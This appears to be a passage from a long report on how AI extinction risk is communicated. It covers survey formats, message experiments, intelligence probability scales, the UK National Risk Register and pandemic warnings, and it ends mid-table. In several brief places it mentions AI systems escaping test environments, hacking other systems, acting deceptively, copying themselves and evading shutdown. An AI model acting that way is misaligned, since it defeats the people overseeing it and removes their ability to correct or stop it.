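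For decisions about regulation, it is more useful to ask people which measures they support and what costs they would accept. Karger raised the possibility that people's policy views vary a lot with how researchers ask for a probability, or not at all. A pollster could test this by asking one random group for a percentage and another for "1 in X" after showing it a list of rare events, then asking both groups about the same safety law. If support were equal, the 600,000-fold gap in reported risk would matter little for that law. If support were lower in the second group, anyone commissioning a poll could reduce the apparent demand for regulation by asking that group's version of the probability question first.

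## Experiments with messages about AI catastrophe

Some researchers have measured how people's views change after they read or hear a message about AI risk, whereas polls record what people already think or what the question leads them to say. The main weakness of these studies is that nearly all measured concern and hardly any checked what participants understood, so most can show that a message persuaded people but not that it informed them.

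### Headlines about catastrophe and concern about present harms

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments. They recruited 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3.

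In each study, one group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, each with a short introductory text. Other groups read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

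The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values for the number of comparisons they made.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
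| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

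The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, but only by about 7% of the length of the scale. In Study 2, the perceived impact of present harms also fell, though the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This was the only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms, and Study 3, which was larger, found no such fall. The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about catastrophe doesn't greatly reduce concern about present harms, though they can't rule out a small reduction.

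The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, arguing that the catastrophe headlines clearly increased concern about present harms, but only Study 1 supports that. He also quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once accepted the argument that warnings about catastrophe distract from present harms. Narayanan now thinks he was wrong about the effect on both individuals and the coalitions that lobby governments, though the experiments tested only individuals.

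The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that people worry much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. Participants rated catastrophe as less likely, but as Mowshowitz points out, a harm that is already happening should be rated more likely. More strangely, participants in Study 3 gave catastrophe about the same impact rating as present harms. They may have been numb to large death tolls, or they may have already rated present harms close to the scale's maximum of 10. Either way, the ratings are little evidence that participants had grasped the size of the possible loss.

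### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

An experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford compared articles with different tones. The researcher randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that powerful future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read no article.

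The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of people who read the fearful article rated the risk of extinction a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also about a third as likely as the control group to rate it a 1. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset its effect.

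All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the United States regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. People who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it. The fearful article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

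These results suggest that the best tone depends on what a campaigner wants people to support. They are tentative because each tone had only one article, so another difference between the articles could explain the results. The researcher also warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The evidence for the links with fear and perceived effectiveness is weaker still, because participants reported these themselves and the researcher didn't vary them separately.

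The result on effectiveness matters for informing people as well as persuading them, because the fearful article made people more worried but gave them no information about whether regulation would work.

### Stories about one victim

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. Her team wrote short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The team asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia about their concern before and after they read one story.

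Concern rose after both kinds of story, but slightly more after stories about an individual. The team attributes the difference to vividness. A caption in the published account wrongly describes the individual stories as less vivid, but the coefficients support the main text. The analysis coded individual victims as 1 and statistical victims as 2, and the coefficient for concern was −0.06, so concern was lower after the statistical stories. Vividness accounted for −0.04 of that, which is consistent with readers finding the statistical stories less vivid and with vividness increasing concern.

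The effect was small, and its explanation is less certain than the effect. The team randomly assigned the type of victim but relied on readers' own ratings of vividness. Another difference between the versions could have made a story both more vivid and more worrying.

The listed risks did not include extinction. The most compelling story was about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent and, unlike the others, was set in the future. A similar story about extinction would convey less than statistics do about the scale of the loss, and nothing about the probability of extinction. The published account acknowledges that vividness can go too far, citing the television series *Chernobyl* and its possible effect on views of nuclear power.

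### Before and after a talk

In March 2026 about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions for 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who also raised counterarguments, and for the last 13 minutes from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the surveys Kestin and Soares gave the audience before and after the event, with both sets of answers matched for 89 people.

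The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. The question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and included the instruction to "assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so 70% is not the audience's overall probability of extinction. Someone who gives 70% under that assumption, but thinks there is an even chance that governments will intervene and cut the risk to 10%, has an overall probability of 40%.

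The rise in the median also exaggerates how much people changed their minds. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the medians of 50% and 70% are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The average of everyone's midpoints rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

People who knew less about the subject were more likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered theirs and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support that.

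The survey had no control group, so the higher estimates could have come from the arguments, pressure to agree with a speaker, or answering twice. Random changes would rarely produce 29 increases and 6 decreases, so something about the evening probably raised estimates. The size of the increase may differ in other audiences, because these people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title.

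Confidence also rose, with the largest increase, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, among people who had known little beforehand. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. It could equally mean that they were persuaded without learning much. A test of understanding could have asked people to explain one of Kestin's counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing may be better able to interpret human values.

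Other before-and-after studies had similar results. *Paper Summary* describes research in which Americans and Dutch people answered questions, saw a media item about human extinction caused by AI, and answered questions again. The items raised awareness of the risk, and people who were more aware of it widely supported government regulation. Everyone saw an item, so this study has no control group either. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a pilot with 100 participants in which short explanations increased concern and support for regulation. It seems fairly easy to increase concern for a few minutes, but none of these studies shows whether the increase lasts.

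### The case for leading with jobs and children

Some people who take extinction seriously think campaigners should lead with other harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not mobilised the public, and gives three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid AI progress unrealistic, and they engage less with dangers unrelated to their own experience. The paper recommends starting with harms people can easily relate to, such as lost jobs and children's attachment to chatbots. It expects public demand for action on these harms to make politicians pay attention to AI in general, including its catastrophic risks.

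Trippenbach's team surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The team wrote three messages about AI on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

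This method ranks messages well but doesn't measure whether any of them changes what people believe or do. If all 18 messages had raised support for AI regulation, one theme would still have come last. A message's appeal also doesn't necessarily predict its effect. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll, about 570 Americans gave their probability of an AI disaster before and after reading an argument for AI risk. One control argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of eleven, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates.

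Effects on opinion may not predict effects on behaviour either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 participants in which AI chatbots tried to persuade people. The outcomes included signing real petitions and donating to charity. The effects on attitudes were not correlated with the effects on behaviour. If that also holds for written messages about AI risk, researchers cannot use a ranking or a change in concern to identify the message that would get people to contact their representative.

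With only three messages per theme, one weak message can bring down a theme's average. A single line about an AI therapist accounted for much of the low score for mental health. In the paper's focus groups, participants cared about losing work but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, which raises doubts about jobs as a way to mobilise people.

In the Oxford experiment, readers of the fearful article said they were more likely than the control group to look for information about AI risk and talk about it. They may not follow through, but their stated intentions fit poorly with the claim that people turn away from reminders of death. In another survey, researchers asked Americans who disagreed with a 2023 statement on AI risk for their reasons. The statement, signed by many AI scientists and executives, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority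 alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. These people may not know their own motives, but their answers suggest that doubts about plausibility and timing are important obstacles to agreement.

The paper's claim that concern about extinction was not clearly growing is now partly out of date. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of American liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61% in 2026, while the figure for conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Axios reported that experts' stated odds of disaster alarmed millions of people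 online that same month.

People can be concerned about AI without making it a priority, and the paper has better support on this point. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June. Although 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The poll predates September's alarm, so the 6% figure may have risen.

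### The case for stating the extinction claim directly

Those who prefer to talk about extinction directly have a moral argument that doesn't depend on message tests. If experts think a technology might kill everyone, people have a right to hear it, and they may be angry later if campaigners decided the public couldn't cope with the news. A group that wants regulation mainly to prevent extinction but talks only about jobs also misleads its audience about its reasons.

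Another argument is that concern about jobs leads to demands for policies about jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports tests of more than 1,000 political videos and finds that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. The example it gives is a promise of guaranteed work, healthcare and housing for people who lose their jobs to AI. A government could deliver this without making an AI catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, a commenter argued that halting AI development would also reduce many present harms, but that fixing those harms one at a time would not prevent extinction.

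Focus groups from summer 2026 suggest that this conflict is smaller than it looks for some policies. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), American conservatives and liberals gave moment-by-moment reactions to scripts about AI. They supported six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. These included measures that could help prevent a catastrophe, such as government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. A campaign for these measures may not need to persuade anyone that extinction is likely. A pause is a more demanding policy, and in the Oxford experiment the fearful article increased support for one the most.

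The same focus groups suggest a way to combine the two approaches. In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script instead described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Catastrophe then seemed much more plausible to participants. The most effective script began with present problems, then described this incident, and then discussed future catastrophe and regulation.

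The change of example is only one possible explanation, because Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts and also changed other parts of the script. For instance, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction.

The incident was relevant evidence that AI can escape human control, but people could not infer from it whether the probability of extinction is 0.4% or 40%. Listeners who are horrified by the incident may not ask how likely extinction is.

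### Studies that come close to varying the stated probability

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read warnings that give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, or the same probability in different formats, and then compared their reactions.

In the main round of an informal poll about arguments for AI risk, 500 participants estimated the probability of extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity develops very advanced AI. After reading one argument, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates.

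A commenter pointed out a likely reason. That argument implied experts put the probability at around 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%. Someone who moves from 11% towards 5% after learning what experts think has understood the message. A campaigner who judges messages by how much they increase concern would discard this one, though it may have been among the most informative. Similarly, in an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. The poll averaged fewer than 50 people per argument, so these patterns need a proper test.

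In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) varied the stated odds of extinction-level disasters, but not in messages about AI. Their experiments had 2,072 participants in total. In the first, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among projects to prevent three independent disasters. For each disaster, participants saw its probability and how much the money would reduce it. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three happened.

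Humanity has to survive all three disasters, so its overall chance is the product of the three survival chances. Working on the disasters that humanity is less likely to survive is therefore more valuable than most people expect. Suppose the chances of surviving two disasters are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% gives an overall chance of 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%. Raising the second to 80% adds eight times as many percentage points but gives an overall chance of only 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%.

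Participants spread the money too evenly. In a model of their choices, they gave the survival chances only about a quarter of the weight that the best strategy required, and they gave the effect of spending about four-fifths of the required weight. The pattern persisted when the instructions emphasised survival.

The experiment shows that people may not use stated odds even when they see them. But it provides little evidence of how they would react to the difference between a 0.4% and a 3% risk. The corresponding chances of survival, 99.6% and 97%, are so close that the best way to divide the money would depend almost entirely on how much each project reduces the risk.

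### A trial that would fill the gap

A direct test could use a short news report about a panel of AI experts. Every version would describe the same event and deadline, such as a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100. Only the panel's probability (0.2%, 2% or 20%) and its format (a percentage, a count out of 1,000 or 1 in X) would vary, giving nine versions. A tenth group would read the report without a number. A probability of 0.1% would be a poor choice because the last two formats would look the same (1 out of 1,000 and 1 in 1,000).

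The researchers would have to invent the panel and tell participants afterwards that it was fictional. If they used real estimates from different people, they couldn't tell whether participants were reacting to the number or to its source.

Participants should give their own estimate in a separate survey a week before the experiment. Otherwise, a fall in concern could look like a failure, even among people whose estimates started above the panel's figure.

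After reading the report, participants would take a short comprehension test, rate their worry and say whether they support a safety rule with a stated cost and effect. Finally, they could sign a real petition, since stated attitudes may not predict action.

The researchers might want to know whether raising the probability from 2% to 20% increases worry by 0.2 standard deviations more in one format than in another. They would need about 780 readers per version for the usual 80% chance of detecting such a difference. Ten versions would require about 7,800 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

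## How officials read and use probabilities

Ministers and their advisers encounter probabilities at work. Some have had training, and many use official terms for likelihood, so they may need a different format from voters. The evidence suggests that officials misread probabilities in much the same ways as everyone else, and differ more in what they want alongside the number. Most of this evidence comes from national security and foreign aid, and none of the experiments on officials concerned AI.

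### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him for the odds. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

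Kent and a colleague responded with a table that gave each of five phrases a number. The lowest, "almost certainly not", meant about 7%, give or take 5 points, which left no phrase for risks between zero and 2%. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility". Under this rule, a sceptic who can't exclude extinction by AI but sees no basis for a figure would say only that it is "possible".

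The agencies never adopted the table as a fixed vocabulary. Opponents, whom Kent nicknamed the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. Kent admitted that many readers would take in only the general idea, however carefully an analyst wrote. But vague wording could also mislead. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The military chiefs put its chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean favourable odds.

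### The British and American word scales

UK and US intelligence agencies now define their probability terms numerically. The table combines the scale in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) with the one in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

| British term | Probability | American term | Probability |
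|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

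The lowest band is far too wide to distinguish most estimates of extinction by AI. In British usage, "remote chance" covers the AI experts' 3%, the superforecasters' 0.4% and Thorstad's 1 in 5 million. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for 0.4%. If an analyst used "almost no chance" for the superforecasters' estimate anyway, a reader who knows the scale would probably think of the middle of the band, 3%, which is the AI experts' estimate.

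Outsiders may also use terms from the British scale without knowing their defined meanings. A campaigner who writes to a ministry that an AI catastrophe is "a realistic possibility" may mean only that the idea should be taken seriously, but an intelligence analyst would read the phrase as a chance of 40% or more.

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, compared the scales then used by the climate panel and by British and American agencies with scales based on evidence about how people use the words. Readers understood the evidence-based scales better. But better wording can't fix a band that is too wide, so the simplest remedy is to state the number whenever the probability is below 5%.

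Other parts of the two systems suit AI better. Both separate the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence, and ODNI bans putting the two in the same sentence because readers confuse them. An analyst could put the probability of extinction by AI at 0.4% and say in a second sentence that confidence is low because there are no past cases. ODNI also tells analysts to consider alternatives when an improbable event could have a large impact, and to name indicators that would change the estimate. For AI, one indicator might be an independent evaluator's report that models can copy themselves and evade shutdown.

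### What officials do when they read numbers

The British guidance explains that it uses words because percentages would make judgements look too precise. American agencies have had the same worry for decades. According to a history published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) points out that by 2015 the DIA's guidance did not condone them.

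If numbers create an illusion of rigour, they should make officials more willing to take risks and less willing to wait for more information. Friedman's team tested this on 407 people at two American military colleges, mostly officers at about the rank of colonel, along with civilian and foreign officials. Participants read invented proposals, such as a raid to rescue hostages, that gave the chances in either words or percentages, then rated their support for acting and for waiting on scales from 1 to 7.

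Giving officials percentages instead of words reduced their support for the raid and increased their support for waiting, the opposite of what critics feared. Among 199 officials who read a single version of the hostage story, average support for the raid was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with percentages, while average support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with percentages. Participants were slightly more confident in their decisions with percentages, but the difference was not statistically significant.

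The result for officials depends heavily on that one story. The other 208 officials read three stories. On average, the format did not clearly change their support for action, and it lowered support significantly only in the same version of the hostage story. Members of the public who took the same test showed a clearer drop across the three stories.

One possible reason is that percentages let readers combine the two probabilities. In words, it was "likely" that the hostages were in the compound and "very likely" that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were there. In numbers, these were 65% and 80%, which multiply to a 52% chance of success, little better than a coin toss. If this explains the result, the officials were reading more carefully. But Friedman's team acknowledges that the officials may just have disliked acting on numbers.

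None of the probabilities in the hostage story was below 35%, so applying the result to a 0.4% risk of extinction is an extrapolation. The effect of extra caution on AI policy is also unclear, because a minister might hesitate either to license a powerful system or to ban it, depending on which seems the riskier step. In both cases, greater willingness to wait for information would favour testing.

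In a second experiment, the 208 officials estimated the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true. Those who answered in percentages had about 14% more error than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because their answers were more extreme. The gap disappeared among the better half of forecasters, so the case for using words instead of percentages is strongest when untrained people produce estimates, and weak when ministers read someone else's.

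### How much accuracy words lose

Friedman, Baker and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament held between 2011 and 2015 to measure how much accuracy is lost when forecasters use words instead of percentages. The forecasters had answered questions about world politics in percentages. The researchers sorted these answers into bands, replaced each with the midpoint of its band, and calculated how much the error grew. They measured error with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

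| Forecasters | Seven bands of the current American scale | Three bands, such as low, medium and high | Two bands, likely and unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.7% | +12% | +31% |
| Untrained people working alone | +0.5% | +6% | +15% |
| Trained people in teams | +0.8% | +18% | +49% |
| Superforecasters | +6% | +236% | +562% |

Most people lose almost no accuracy by using the current American scale, but the best forecasters lose more because their fine distinctions contain real information. The table also counts against a practitioner's argument in The Cipher Brief that analysts would do better with broader ranges. Analysts might use such ranges more often, but those who already give numbers would lose accuracy.

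The Brier score probably understates how much rounding matters for forecasts of extinction. If a forecaster says 0.4% and the event doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.000016. Rounding the forecast up to 3% raises the error to 0.0009. Both errors are tiny compared with the 0.25 that someone would score by always answering 50%, yet the two forecasts differ by 208 million expected deaths. The tournament also can't show whether anyone can make such distinctions decades ahead, because the average forecast was for an event less than three months away.

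### Framing, updating and overconfidence

Politicians and officials seem prone to the same framing effects as the public. In the standard test, people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. More people choose the gamble when they are told that 400 will die under the first programme than when they are told that 200 will be saved. In 2018 Lior Sheffer and colleagues reported experiments in which such wording strongly affected the risks that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel would take. The politicians were at least as prone to common decision errors as other citizens. Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri also found framing effects among staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry, though group discussion reduced some of the biases.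 Briefings for ministers, like those for the public, should therefore give the chances of both extinction and survival.

Officials also have trouble with uncertainty around an estimate. In experiments at development-bank workshops, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville showed policymakers and researchers study results on aid programmes and measured how their beliefs changed. Participants responded more to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the margin of error. If ministers treat AI estimates similarly, they will respond more to a reassuring forecast than to an alarming one, and a range printed beside a median may have little influence on them. A sentence explaining why the range is wide may work better, but nobody has tested this with AI forecasts.

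*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) is the largest study of officials' own judgement. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 estimates, mostly about current facts such as defence spending. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. Unlike the 2017 experiment, the study found no meaningful difference between words and numbers.

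An official's 10% for an AI catastrophe can't be converted to 32%, because the 32% figure depends on the mix of true and false statements in the survey, and a question about extinction is very different from one about defence budgets. Encouragingly, officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence had a better average Brier score (0.274) than those who didn't (0.291). A short warning at the top of a briefing would be easy to try, though the one in the survey taught officials to be less certain and didn't teach them to distinguish 0.4% from 0.004%.

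### The National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) lets readers compare unlikely disasters. It is the public version of the government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country, and is aimed at people who plan for emergencies. Each main entry describes a scenario and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The next table gives the bands from the *National Risk Register 2023* (2023). Besides deaths, the impact score covers economic cost, disruption of services and other harms.

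| Level | Likelihood | Deaths in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

The likelihood and death scales are both logarithmic, with each boundary five times the one below. One step up in deaths therefore roughly offsets one step down in likelihood, which makes expected loss easy to compare. Likelihood covers five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks.

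An extinction-level event and an accident that killed 1,100 people would both get the top impact score. If the scale kept rising in multiples of five, the death of everyone in Britain, about 69 million people, would be at level 11. Because the scale stops at 5, a 0.1% chance of 2,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of 69 million go in the same square, although the expected deaths are 2 and 69,000. The register calls level 5 "catastrophic", so an official used to that meaning may take "catastrophic AI risk" to mean something far smaller than the tournament's threshold of 800 million deaths.

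The likelihood scale groups very small probabilities together at its lowest level. In 2022, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI by 2030 was one in a million and the AI experts' was one in 5,000, and both belong at level 1. Turner's figure of one in three over ten years is level 4, since it comes to about 18% over five years if the risk is spread evenly. A five-year window also excludes nearly all of the risk in the superforecasters' forecast, most of which falls after 2050, so even an official who fully accepted that forecast would have to score the danger close to zero.

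The scenario in each entry is a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of an event after planners have discarded highly unlikely variations. This gives a hospital or a water company something specific to prepare for. In one scenario from the 2026 edition, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, hackers take control of a water company's systems and supplies take months to recover. When the method is applied to AI, readers can mistake the scenario for a prediction, as some did during the 2009 flu pandemic, and planners may discard extinction as too unlikely before anyone scores it.

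This is defensible for emergency planning, because no stockpile or evacuation plan would help after everyone had died. Officials would have to prevent extinction, and their choice of measures depends on differences in probability and scale that the register doesn't record. A reasonable worst case would suit smaller AI incidents better, such as an escaped AI agent that disrupts payments for a week.

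The register has so far treated AI mainly as a background condition. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the government keeps all risks under review and that the 2025 edition already mentioned AI as a chronic risk. Chronic risks are long-running problems that the register discusses separately and does not place on its grid of likelihood and impact. The July 2026 edition added seven risks, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) highlights interference in democracy and cyber attacks. Defence Online's account (2026) describes AI as making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common.

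### Reasons beside the number

Officials may set aside a probability even when they understand it. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said a policymaker would find it very hard to rely on a "black box number" from a group of strangers recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who explain which mechanisms matter. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), makes a similar point and adds that explanations won't be enough either, because policymakers want to know what to do now. These are informed judgements by people who run forecasting projects, and the proposal doesn't test them on officials. They are plausible because a minister has to defend decisions in public, and would struggle to do so by citing a median forecast of 0.4% without being able to explain it.

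Karger still wants officials to have the numbers. He argues that people in hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. Published reference forecasts would give them a common starting point, so that a senator could say "I'm much less worried than these forecasters, because they've overlooked this". He compares this with inflation, for which economists have regularly surveyed professional forecasters since the 1960s.

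The analogy with inflation forecasts is only partly convincing. Everyone learns within a year or two whether an inflation forecast was right, so users know how far to trust the next one. Reference forecasts of extinction would never get this feedback. But if the question stayed the same, they would show whether expert opinion was moving, which is more information than most legislators have now.

Many officials have felt unprepared for such discussions. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in the spring of 2022 and another 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Yet 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while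 30% felt adequately informed, and about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers. These results are dated and cover town and county officials. A more recent survey by the Institute for Security and Technology covered national security leaders.

Prominent official statements about AI in 2026 have relied on words and scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an October statement to Parliament, Britain's AI minister said the country must prepare for "the possibility of serious incidents" in which AI agents act beyond their instructions (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that a tipping point might be near, after which AI would improve itself without human direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 nations supported, reviews research on harms including deepfakes,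 biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The first edition, from January 2025, used only words to describe expert opinion on losing control of AI. Some experts thought it implausible, some likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe.

Governments have good reasons for this caution. A government that published a figure would seem to endorse one camp in an unresolved dispute, and opponents would quote it for years. A scenario also describes the kind of event to prepare for, which a percentage can't do. But "modest likelihood" could describe the superforecasters' 0.4% or a probability twenty times higher, and these would justify very different budgets. An MP who wants to know what odds a minister has in mind currently has to ask, as the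 State Department official did in 1951. A government that doesn't want to give its own estimate could still publish other people's beside its scenario, with names, dates and definitions.

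## The record from pandemics

Governments have had to warn the public about pandemics that could kill huge numbers of people while the danger was still uncertain. Lipsitch (2009) wrote in *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* that officials have to decide while the threat is still modest, and weigh the small but nearly certain harm of acting against an uncertain chance of something worse. Four episodes since 1976 show how officials described that chance and what followed. These are case histories, so they can't show what different wording would have achieved.

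### Swine flu in the United States, 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One recruit died, 13 fell ill, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught it. The virus resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. People under 50 had no immunity to the new virus. But health officials found no human-to-human spread anywhere else.

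Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed what happened next at the request of a later health secretary. On 10 March expert advisers met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency responsible for epidemics. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They didn't share these estimates at the meeting because they regarded them as personal judgements, not science. Over the next two weeks the message changed as it moved up the government.

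| Who was speaking | Audience | How they described the chance |
|---|---|---|
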